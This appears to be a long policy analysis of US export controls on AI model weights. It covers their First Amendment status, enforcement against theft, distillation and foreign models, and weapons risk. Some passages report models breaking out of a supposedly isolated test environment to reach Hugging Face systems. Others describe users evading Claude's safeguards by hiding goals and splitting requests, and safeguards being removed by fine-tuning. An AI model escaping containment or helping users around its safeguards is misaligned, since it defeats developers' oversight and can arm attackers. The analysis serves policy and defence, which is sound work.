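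Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law restricting the transfer of weights targets the dangerous things they make possible, not their expressive content, since they generally have none. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions of this kind, even on source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for instance, the federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. But a judge issued that order after a trial, so the case gives less support to an agency that wants to require a license before publication.

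Films are also an imperfect comparison, because a filmmaker decides what the audience will see, while a developer doesn't know what a model will write for its millions of users. The research argument is also too broad. Biologists learn a great deal by exchanging and altering virus samples, but nobody concludes that a virus is speech.

The case against protection therefore seems stronger for weights in general than for a model that a university group publishes with a paper on how it works. A court could uphold a license requirement overall and still find that officials had applied it unconstitutionally to that group, roughly as Nelson suggested for Bernstein.

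### What the government would have to show

The government's task depends on how a court classifies the weights and the purpose of the rule.

| How a court sees the control | Level of review | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | Rational basis | a legitimate aim and a reasonable link between the rule and that aim |
| Weights are speech, but the rule targets their function | Intermediate scrutiny | an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, a real harm that the rule directly reduces, and no more restriction of speech than that requires |
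| Weights are speech, and the rule targets their content | Strict scrutiny | a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it |

Requiring a license before publication raises the separate issue of prior restraint. The *Bernstein* majority thought a licensing system needed safeguards whether or not it targeted content. The government would now have a better answer to this argument because of *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). The Supreme Court held there that a city could require permits for large park events without all the *Freedman* safeguards, under rules that had nothing to do with what people said at the events. The rules still had to include standards clear enough to limit officials' discretion and let a court check their decisions.

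BIS would win easily if weights are not speech, but intermediate scrutiny would be harder to satisfy. National security is an important interest, but *Junger* also requires the government to prove that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation materially reduces it. The limited evidence that NTIA found in 2024 would probably not have met that standard. The government now has stronger evidence, including the British and American assessment of Kimi K3's ability to write exploits.

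The second half of the test may be harder to meet. An American license requirement does not stop Moonshot from publishing in China. If an American company wanted to publish a model no better than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, officials would struggle to explain what refusing a license would achieve. They would have a much stronger case for refusing one if the model were well ahead of every published model. The floating threshold in 4E091 reflected similar reasoning, although BIS applied it only to closed models.

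The government could also try to justify a prior restraint directly on national security grounds. According to a note in *Bernstein*, it would have to prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The damage from published weights may be irreparable, but it usually depends on what a later user does with them, so immediacy would be hard to prove. The closest precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a trial judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

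Lawyers disagree about how far this lets the government regulate open models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told NTIA that the government may need to tailor its policies on these models to the First Amendment (CDT (2024)). *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only limited ways to regulate them (Thorlin (2026)).

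### Safeguards without an answer

Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is a sensible precaution. If the *Bernstein* decision had stood, the government would have been unable to enforce its encryption rules against Bernstein because of how it had designed the licensing process, even though the judges never held that encryption couldn't be regulated.

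BIS did not design 4E091 to license publication, so the control had less need of such protections. But a control with the same design that covered open weights would do poorly under the standards in *Bernstein*.

The operation count was a far more definite criterion than whether an export serves the national interest, but the rest of the rule was vaguer. The floating threshold depended on an official estimate, and BIS described its policy for judging applications in three different ways and did not say what would overcome a presumption of denial.

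**A fixed deadline.** Applicants would have used the general licensing procedure, which still has the 90-day period and allows referral to the President. The *Bernstein* majority objected to that combination.

ECRA exempts Commerce's export decisions from ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but it could not ask a judge to decide whether BIS had weighed the evidence properly.

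4E091 was furthest from *Freedman* on the burden of proof. Where BIS presumed denial, the applicant had to show why it should get a license, whereas *Freedman* would require officials to justify a refusal.

BIS could have fixed the criteria and the deadline itself, but Congress would probably have to change the provision on judicial review. Weights cannot be recalled once published, so a missed deadline or a slow judge could be disastrous. Under *Freedman*, the censor may hold up publication briefly while a court decides, which partly addresses this risk. Officials could show the judge classified test results in private, but they could not delay a model indefinitely without having to defend the decision.

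If weights are not speech, these safeguards would delay the government in ways the Constitution does not require. They would still help guard against officials abusing their discretion. In August 2026, federal judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech by blacklisting the company as a supply-chain risk (MINT Research, 2026). The judge did not need to decide whether weights are speech, because officials can use almost any power over a company's business to punish it for what it says.

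Publishing model weights does not currently require a federal license. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) objects that the order means little if officials can severely restrict a model after its release, as they did with Fable 5 ten days later.

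The same problem would arise if the government extended its voluntary review of new models to open weights, as MacCarthy (2026) recommends in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. A truly voluntary review restrains no one, but if developers take part because they fear a letter like Anthropic's, a court might treat the review as a de facto license. The court would then look for clear criteria, but it is still unclear even which models the framework covers, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

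## Whether controls on weights can be enforced

BIS never enforced 4E091, so nobody knows how many companies would have broken the rule or how many of them BIS would have caught. There is better evidence about how a barred user, such as a Chinese military laboratory, could get hold of a controlled model or something nearly as good. There are four main routes:

- A company that holds the weights hands them over knowingly.
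- Someone steals the weights.
- A rival uses the model online and trains its own model on the answers (distillation).
- A foreign developer builds an equally capable model.

A license requirement directly addresses only the knowing transfer. Whether it also helps with theft, distillation and foreign models is harder to say.

### The case that enforcement is hopeless

Customs officers can open a crate of chips and check the serial numbers, but they can't inspect weights sent abroad as encrypted internet traffic. BIS also visits buyers to check that sensitive exports are still there. An inspector could confirm that a foreign data center held the weights, but couldn't rule out that someone had copied them.

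Smugglers get around controls on physical goods too. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper by Vinicius Santana Gomes, describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Justice Department had broken up the network by December 2025.

Leaked weights are also harder to contain than smuggled chips. A single leak can make a weights control fail completely, while a chip control can fail many times and still slow a rival down, because each smuggled chip adds only a little computing power. In early 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. A year later, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's unreleased models.

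The risk of a leak grows with the number of copies. Suppose twenty data centers hold a model's weights and each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing them, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent, in one year and about 45 percent over three years. But closed weights lose most of their value to a thief within about half a year, as open models catch up, so the control only has to hold for months. Over six months, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent.

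The encryption controls of the 1990s are the usual example of export controls that failed. Woodward and Rogoyski write that cryptographic knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressed for change, and that the United States had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. *The Open Weight Paradox* concludes from this that export controls work reasonably well for physical objects that officials can trace, such as uranium centrifuges, but poorly for software that anyone can copy. Gomes thinks that weights are more like encryption than centrifuges, and that governments should therefore regulate the chips instead.

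The comparison with encryption fits published weights, which are Gomes's subject, better than closed ones. A competent programmer anywhere could write strong encryption from a published paper, but nobody can reproduce the weights of Claude Fable 5 from a description of the model. A rival has to get a copy of the weights or train a comparable model on thousands of chips. Software companies also had to give customers the encryption itself, whereas the developer of a closed model can sell access to it without releasing the weights.

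The encryption controls partly worked. American companies obeyed them for years by selling weakened versions of their products abroad, but the controls could not stop foreign competitors and volunteers from supplying strong encryption.

Centrifuges can also be copied from leaked designs, but model weights are harder to control because a thief can use them sooner. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which then needed years to build a working enrichment plant. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, and a few dozen would be enough for a model the size of Kimi K3.

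### Companies that hand over weights

The best argument that the controls can be enforced is that a handful of American developers and their cloud providers hold nearly all the leading closed models. These companies are easy to find, and they have offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States. Under ECRA, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and BIS can also bar a company from exporting. The companies also have little reason to risk an illegal sale, because the weights cost far more to develop than most single buyers would pay for them.

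The controls are most vulnerable to deception. Under 4E091, a recipient's eligibility depended on where its ultimate parent was headquartered, which a buyer might hide. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious link to itself and used it to resell access to American models. A developer that sold weights to such a company could break the rule without knowing it. But developers rarely sell weights, and they can investigate a buyer much more thoroughly than each of their online customers.

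Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours. That order was easy to enforce because the government was dealing with a known American company that could comply by switching off its own service, and anyone could see that it had done so. An order not to copy a file is harder to enforce because outsiders can't see whether a company is obeying it.

The order also showed little about how well controls work against parties that don't want to comply. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, yet it says that operators affiliated with Alibaba exchanged over 151 million messages with the model between May and July 2026. The company had trouble blocking this one determined rival, even though it could cut off all users in an afternoon. A control that relies on a developer to keep others out is only as effective as the developer's defenses.

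BIS would have few people to check compliance. In fiscal 2024, it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million to oversee all dual-use exports, with about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for fiscal 2026, which is still very little for tracing chips through resellers in dozens of countries.

Controls on closed weights would be easier to enforce because so few companies export them. BIS could assign an official to each major developer and inspect its transfer records. The official would need to understand data-center networks, a different skill from reading shipping documents. Foreign-made weights would be much harder to oversee. BIS claimed jurisdiction over models trained abroad on American chips, but it could not inspect a lab in the Emirates without local cooperation.

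### Theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, is the standard study of how to protect weights. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| RAND security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
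| SL3 | criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by those agencies |

RAND's highest threat level is an operation with about a thousand specialists, years of preparation and up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet defend against such an operation, and that building the defenses would take years and need government help.

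Attackers have since gained AI models that can carry out parts of a cyberattack, a tool that RAND only partly anticipated in its categories. Woodward and Rogoyski report tests in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had AI models attack a simulated company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65.

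Anthropic describes similar changes in real attacks. A lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. In one case, an attacker used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. RAND had defined attackers partly by their staff and money, so a small group with AI may now be able to do what RAND once expected only from a larger one. A developer that met SL3 in 2024 may therefore be less safe today with the same defenses.

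Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems. The British center found that attacks by AI models tended to be fairly easy to detect. The campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a well-run lab should not have.

No one is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model from its developer, although people have taken other valuable material from AI companies. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers, which he had copied without Google noticing at the time.

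In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment it believed was isolated, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their weights did not get out, but a developer that is wrong about which machines are isolated may also be wrong about where its weights could go.

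The Chinese campaigns to copy Claude provide some indirect evidence that its weights were still secure in mid-2026. A company that had them would have had little reason to send millions of questions through fake accounts. But an intelligence agency could have stolen the weights without sharing them with Chinese companies, and a successful theft might remain secret for years.

Large weight files are easier to defend because they take longer to copy over a network. At a gigabit a second, a 2.8-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3, takes a little over six hours to send. If a developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits a second, the same transfer takes about 26 days, which gives a monitor a good chance of noticing it. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits. They do less to stop an insider who can reach the storage devices, and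 they protect smaller models less well. Developers also have to move weights between data centers regularly, so a large transfer is not always suspicious.

A license requirement does little to deter a thief, who is already committing serious crimes. But stolen weights would remain subject to US export law, so a foreign company that bought them or an American cloud provider that hosted them would be taking a legal risk. That risk might keep large companies with American business from using the weights, but it would not stop a military. If the thief posted the weights online, the control might no longer apply, because published information is exempt.

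The government can also require companies to protect the weights. BIS did this with the storage conditions in 4E091, but they applied only to weights that companies exported under the license exception. A developer that kept its weights in California did not have to meet them, even though American data centers are the most obvious target. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it is not a federal standard. Export controls are an awkward way to set a federal standard because they normally take effect only when something leaves the country or reaches a foreign person.

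### Distillation

Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller versions that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about secretly distilling a competitor's model. The competitor's weights never leave its servers, so a control on transferring weights does not apply.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The company's September report described further campaigns and attributed them to seven Chinese labs in all.

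| Company | Exchanges in the February statement | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
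| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total | – |

Anthropic also said in September that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It said Moonshot used a network of 5,380 accounts, Xiaomi more than 1,500 and Zhipu 273. The seventh lab, SenseTime, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic.

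The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) summarizes a letter to US senators in which Anthropic said operators linked to Alibaba used about 25,000 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after June 5.

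OpenAI made a similar accusation in a February memo to the House committee on competition with China. It said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs and had developed new ways around its defenses, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had hidden where their requests came from and written code to collect answers automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment, according to The News.

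The US government has backed the companies. In an April memo described by ASIS International, White House official Michael Kratsios accused China and other foreign actors of distillation campaigns. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

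Some details in the warning are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, many months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the dates they give for the copying are wrong. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, so the data could have shaped only the last stage of training.

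EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector depends on distillation. A rough calculation suggests that the answers are a small part of the training data. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2 percent of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Such data can still matter a great deal in later training, when a model learns how to reason and use tools. The campaigns almost certainly happened on a large scale, but the published evidence doesn't show that they are the core of Chinese AI development.

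#### How much a copy learns

A distilled model can come fairly close to the original on some tasks. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports an experiment in which Anthropic trained models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on its full written reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Anthropic now shows users summaries partly because they are less useful for copying the model, but a copier can still learn a lot from them.

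Anthropic also says its research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Kratsios, however, warned that distilled models may appear comparable only on selected benchmarks. Both can be true, because general reasoning helps with dangerous tasks, but a model that imitates another's answers may do less well on problems that differ from its training data.

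#### What a license would add

The diffusion rule would not have stopped any of these exchanges, because BIS deliberately left online use unrestricted. The synthetic-data note in 4E091 would have applied only after a rival had trained its own model. Even then, copied answers that made up 2 percent of the training would have fallen well below the note's 10 percent threshold, and publishing the weights would have exempted the new model anyway.

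Commerce could require a license for online access, as it did in June, but the legal duty would fall on the developer. Anthropic could then be liable for serving an Alibaba employee who had lied about their identity. This would give developers a stronger reason to check their customers, and they may need one. Anthropic said in October that it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, and that doing nothing would have been easier.

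Technical defenses have achieved more so far. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic based this estimate on traffic it has detected, so the true reduction could be smaller. The paper describes the methods as limits on access to Claude's reasoning, filters that block attempts to extract it, and penalties for accounts that keep trying. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack.

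Copiers blocked by one model's safeguards can also switch to another model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. The security agencies recommend that American companies share information about attacks, improve detection and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers, none of which involves an export license.

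Restricting access to known customers may work even better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. A selective release protects a model from copying because few people can query it, but it also gives up most of the benefits of foreign use.

Anthropic argues that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, strengthens the case for controls on chips, because a rival needs advanced chips both to copy at scale and to train its own model. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it has supported those controls for years and competes with the labs it accuses. The argument is still sound within limits, because a company needs chips to train a model on the answers it collects, and a company with few chips can use fewer answers.

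#### Barred users who reach the original

Some barred users may have used Claude without knowing it. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic thinks one of the users was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and was analyzing surveillance footage of a particular person. Claude also received requests through DeepSeek from someone working with data from an agency of Russia's Defense Ministry.

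If these reports are accurate, the people US policymakers most wanted to keep away from advanced AI were using a leading American model without obtaining its weights. A developer can cut off this access once it finds the user accounts, which it could not do if the weights were stolen. But for a single task, such as analyzing one set of images, access to the model's answers may be enough.

### Equal models built abroad

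The control cannot apply to a foreign developer that trains a comparable model without American technology. If the developer uses American chips, BIS could claim jurisdiction under its foreign direct product rule, but a Chinese developer such as Moonshot would be unlikely to ask the US government for permission to send its weights to a Chinese customer. Moonshot also publishes its weights, which would have exempted them from the control.

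How much this matters depends on how good the foreign model is at the task in question. Woodward and Rogoyski give the detailed results of the British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for 41 flaws in a browser component: tasks in which the model gained full ability to run its own code | 0 | 20 on average |
| Simulated company network with 32 steps: average step reached | 17 | 28.5 |
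| Same network: complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison applies better to stolen weights than to ordinary customer access. Someone who stole the weights of a leading closed model in July 2026 would have gained a much better hacking tool than the model Moonshot was about to publish. But Moonshot's model could already break into a weakly defended network on its own some of the time, and an export control could not have prevented that.

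Few countries can build such substitutes. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models. For most barred users, the alternative to an American closed model is therefore a Chinese open one. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could restrict its companies' future models too, for example if someone used one against Chinese interests.

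Matching last year's models keeps getting easier. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and cheaper hardware lowers the cost further. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than $10 million to replicate in 2026. Weight controls can't slow this trend, and chip controls can slow it only for developers that need more chips than they can get.

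A control may also encourage other countries to build substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to AI with satellite navigation. GPS was free, but Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems because Washington could deny them access in a crisis. A control on weights alone would probably create less pressure to build substitutes than a control on access, since most foreign customers never expected to receive the weights. The June order cut off customers in allied countries, which gave them a much better reason to look for alternatives.

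### Governing the chips instead

Gomes wants governments to rely on hardware because chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. *The Open Weight Paradox* proposes three rules for future AI chips. The chips would have to keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines so that copies would not run elsewhere, and check in periodically with an oversight body or lose some functions.

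Tying a model to approved machines would help most against theft, since a stolen file would not run on other hardware. But existing chips lack such limits and would keep working for years. Gomes also acknowledges that most current systems for protecting a model while it runs depend on ordinary processors, which are on average about twelve times slower at this work than AI chips. Chipmakers would have to adopt the new design, and customers would have to trust that no government could misuse it to switch off their computers.

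Hardware controls don't remove the problem of a single leak, either. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a tamper-resistant chip design of the kind Gomes favors. They concede that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to take a powerful model out of the protected system.

Aarne and Petrie's example of factory inspections shows why this is difficult. If inspectors thoroughly test one in every thousand devices, the chance of catching at least one from a batch of n compromised devices is 1 − 0.999^n. That is about 63 percent for a batch of a thousand and 0.1 percent for a single device. The inspections would work much better against a rival that needs thousands of altered chips to train a model than against a thief who needs one to extract its weights. They would add other defenses, such as assigning devices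 to customers at random, but someone would still have to guard the weights.

Gomes accepts that licensing and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. Hardware rules could therefore supplement weight controls, but they did not exist in time to replace those controls in 2026.

### Which routes the control reaches

A license requirement for weights can be enforced against the companies that hold them. It helps prevent theft only if it also requires good security, which the 2025 rule did not do for American data centers, where most of the weights were. It does not prevent distillation or foreign development, the two routes with the most evidence of actual use. There is no known case of an American lab knowingly giving its best closed weights to a barred user. The control would thus have been easiest to enforce where companies already had the strongest reasons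 to comply. It could still have mattered if those reasons had weakened, for example if a struggling developer had received a large offer for its weights, but better security at American data centers would probably have done more to keep the weights from barred users.

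## What weight controls could do against weapons of mass destruction

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the control on model weights partly by the danger that AI would help people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In the diffusion rule, it relied on two government assessments from 2024. In February, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that AI models could make it easier for non-experts to develop such weapons. In April, the Department of Homeland Security reached a similar conclusion about both governments and private groups.

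BIS gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a model could supply protocols and help troubleshoot failed experiments, so that non-experts could design and produce a weapon cheaply.

A control on weights reduces this danger only if four things are true:

1. The model gives an attacker real ability, beyond what the internet already offers.
2. A developer that keeps the weights private can stop the attacker from getting that help online.
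3. Someone who obtains the weights can get around the safeguards.
4. The attacker can't get equally good help from another model.

The two assessments mostly support the first claim, and they describe what AI might do in the future. Most of the test results came after the rule, and nearly all of them concern biology.

### How much models help people without training

Language models help novices a great deal with problems they can solve at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Experts with only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with language models beat them on three.

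The largest public trial in a real laboratory had a much weaker result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either leading models with safety filters switched off (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

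The AI group did do better on smaller measures. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. Their estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32. That would raise the internet group's 6.6% completion rate to about 9%, or about 16% at the top of the range. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

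This trial comes closest to testing BIS's forecast. Government experts had expected models trained with about 10^26 operations to lower the barriers significantly, and Epoch AI's rough estimate for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's leading model when the trial began, is close to that. The result does not support the forecast, but so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. METR (2026), an account by one of the trial's organizers, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. It adds that the participants may have used the models poorly. For example, about 40% never uploaded an image, although the models could have used photographs to diagnose problems.

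In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the cause of the weak result in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants first had to choose materials, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis credited 56 members of the AI group with the right choice, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate in the hands-on part was up to 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

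Rodriguez and Mak work at SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, as do Jia and Bostock. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that lab inexperience is weak protection because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. The 2025 trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without any AI. But only about one in fifteen of that group finished the three core tasks, so combining basic skills was much harder than learning one of them. A new trial with 2026 models would be more informative than further study of the 2025 trial.

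Developers have had to make decisions without waiting for such trials. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, aimed at certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company called this a precaution, because the model's test results had improved too much to rule out the danger. Anthropic later wrote that its 2025 models were still far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The two statements are compatible, because the 2025 safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

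Anthropic says its current models are much better at complex scientific work, and it has tightened the safeguards again. No public trial has tested whether AI helps teams of experts in the laboratory. METR expects such a trial to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

### Whether safeguards on hosted models work

In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that they could have obtained a plan for a weapon. Much of the information also has legitimate uses, so a model that refused every such question would be of little use to biologists.

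The same ambiguity arises when a developer investigates a customer. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz describes several scientists who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. In May 2026, one asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts but could not tell whether the scientists wanted a weapon or a vaccine. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which goes further than Anthropic's evidence.

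Anthropic's September report also describes a case involving missiles, which US export rules treat together with weapons of mass destruction. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for several weapons, including a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got others through by hiding its goals and splitting the work across many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

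None of these users had or needed the weights, and 4E091 would not have required a license for what they did. But Anthropic could detect them and close their accounts only because the model was running on computers it controlled. METR adds that a developer can strengthen a closed model's safeguards after release if a later test shows they are too weak. A weight control helps developers keep both abilities, though it doesn't improve the safeguards themselves.

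### What changes when someone has the weights

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Many users lack the skill or motive to do this, so the main concern is a determined attacker. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove the safeguards in minutes.

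The same paper notes that the safeguards of closed models can also be removed. In an earlier experiment, researchers removed those of an OpenAI model with ten training examples, through the company's fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. However, a developer can inspect the examples submitted to such a service or withdraw it, and can do neither once a customer has the weights.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered models of 6.9 billion parameters resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation.

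Even so, the attack in this test takes little computation. The diffusion rule's formula gives 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8), or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which one Nvidia A100 running at its rated speed could do in 11 hours. Training a model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3 on the same number of tokens would take one chip about a week, although a model that large might need more or fewer tokens. The computation would be no obstacle for a government. An amateur would also have to collect the text and know how to train a model, so filtering protects better against small groups than against governments.

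### Whether the attacker could use another model

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months in general ability and cybersecurity. No public estimate seems to exist for biology. But the best open model of late 2026 outperforms every model from mid-2025 on general tests, so anyone can probably get at least as much help from a downloaded model as the participants in the 2025 trial had.

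Some of the weapons developers in Anthropic's report already had alternatives. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to plan attacks on air defenses also ran another model on an internal network. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that would keep working without Claude. In all the weapons cases, the users worked with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which would be harder to replace.

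### Biological models far below the threshold

BIS's example of a model trained on chemical or biological data fits poorly with its threshold of 10^26 training operations. Specialized biological models are much smaller than general language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), for example, studies models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters that learn patterns in protein sequences. By the usual formula, even the largest would need about 5.6 quadrillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

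Executive Order 14110 set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In the diffusion rule, BIS quoted the order's definition of model weights but did not adopt the lower threshold. A protein model with 3 billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens, so small models could have stayed below even that threshold.

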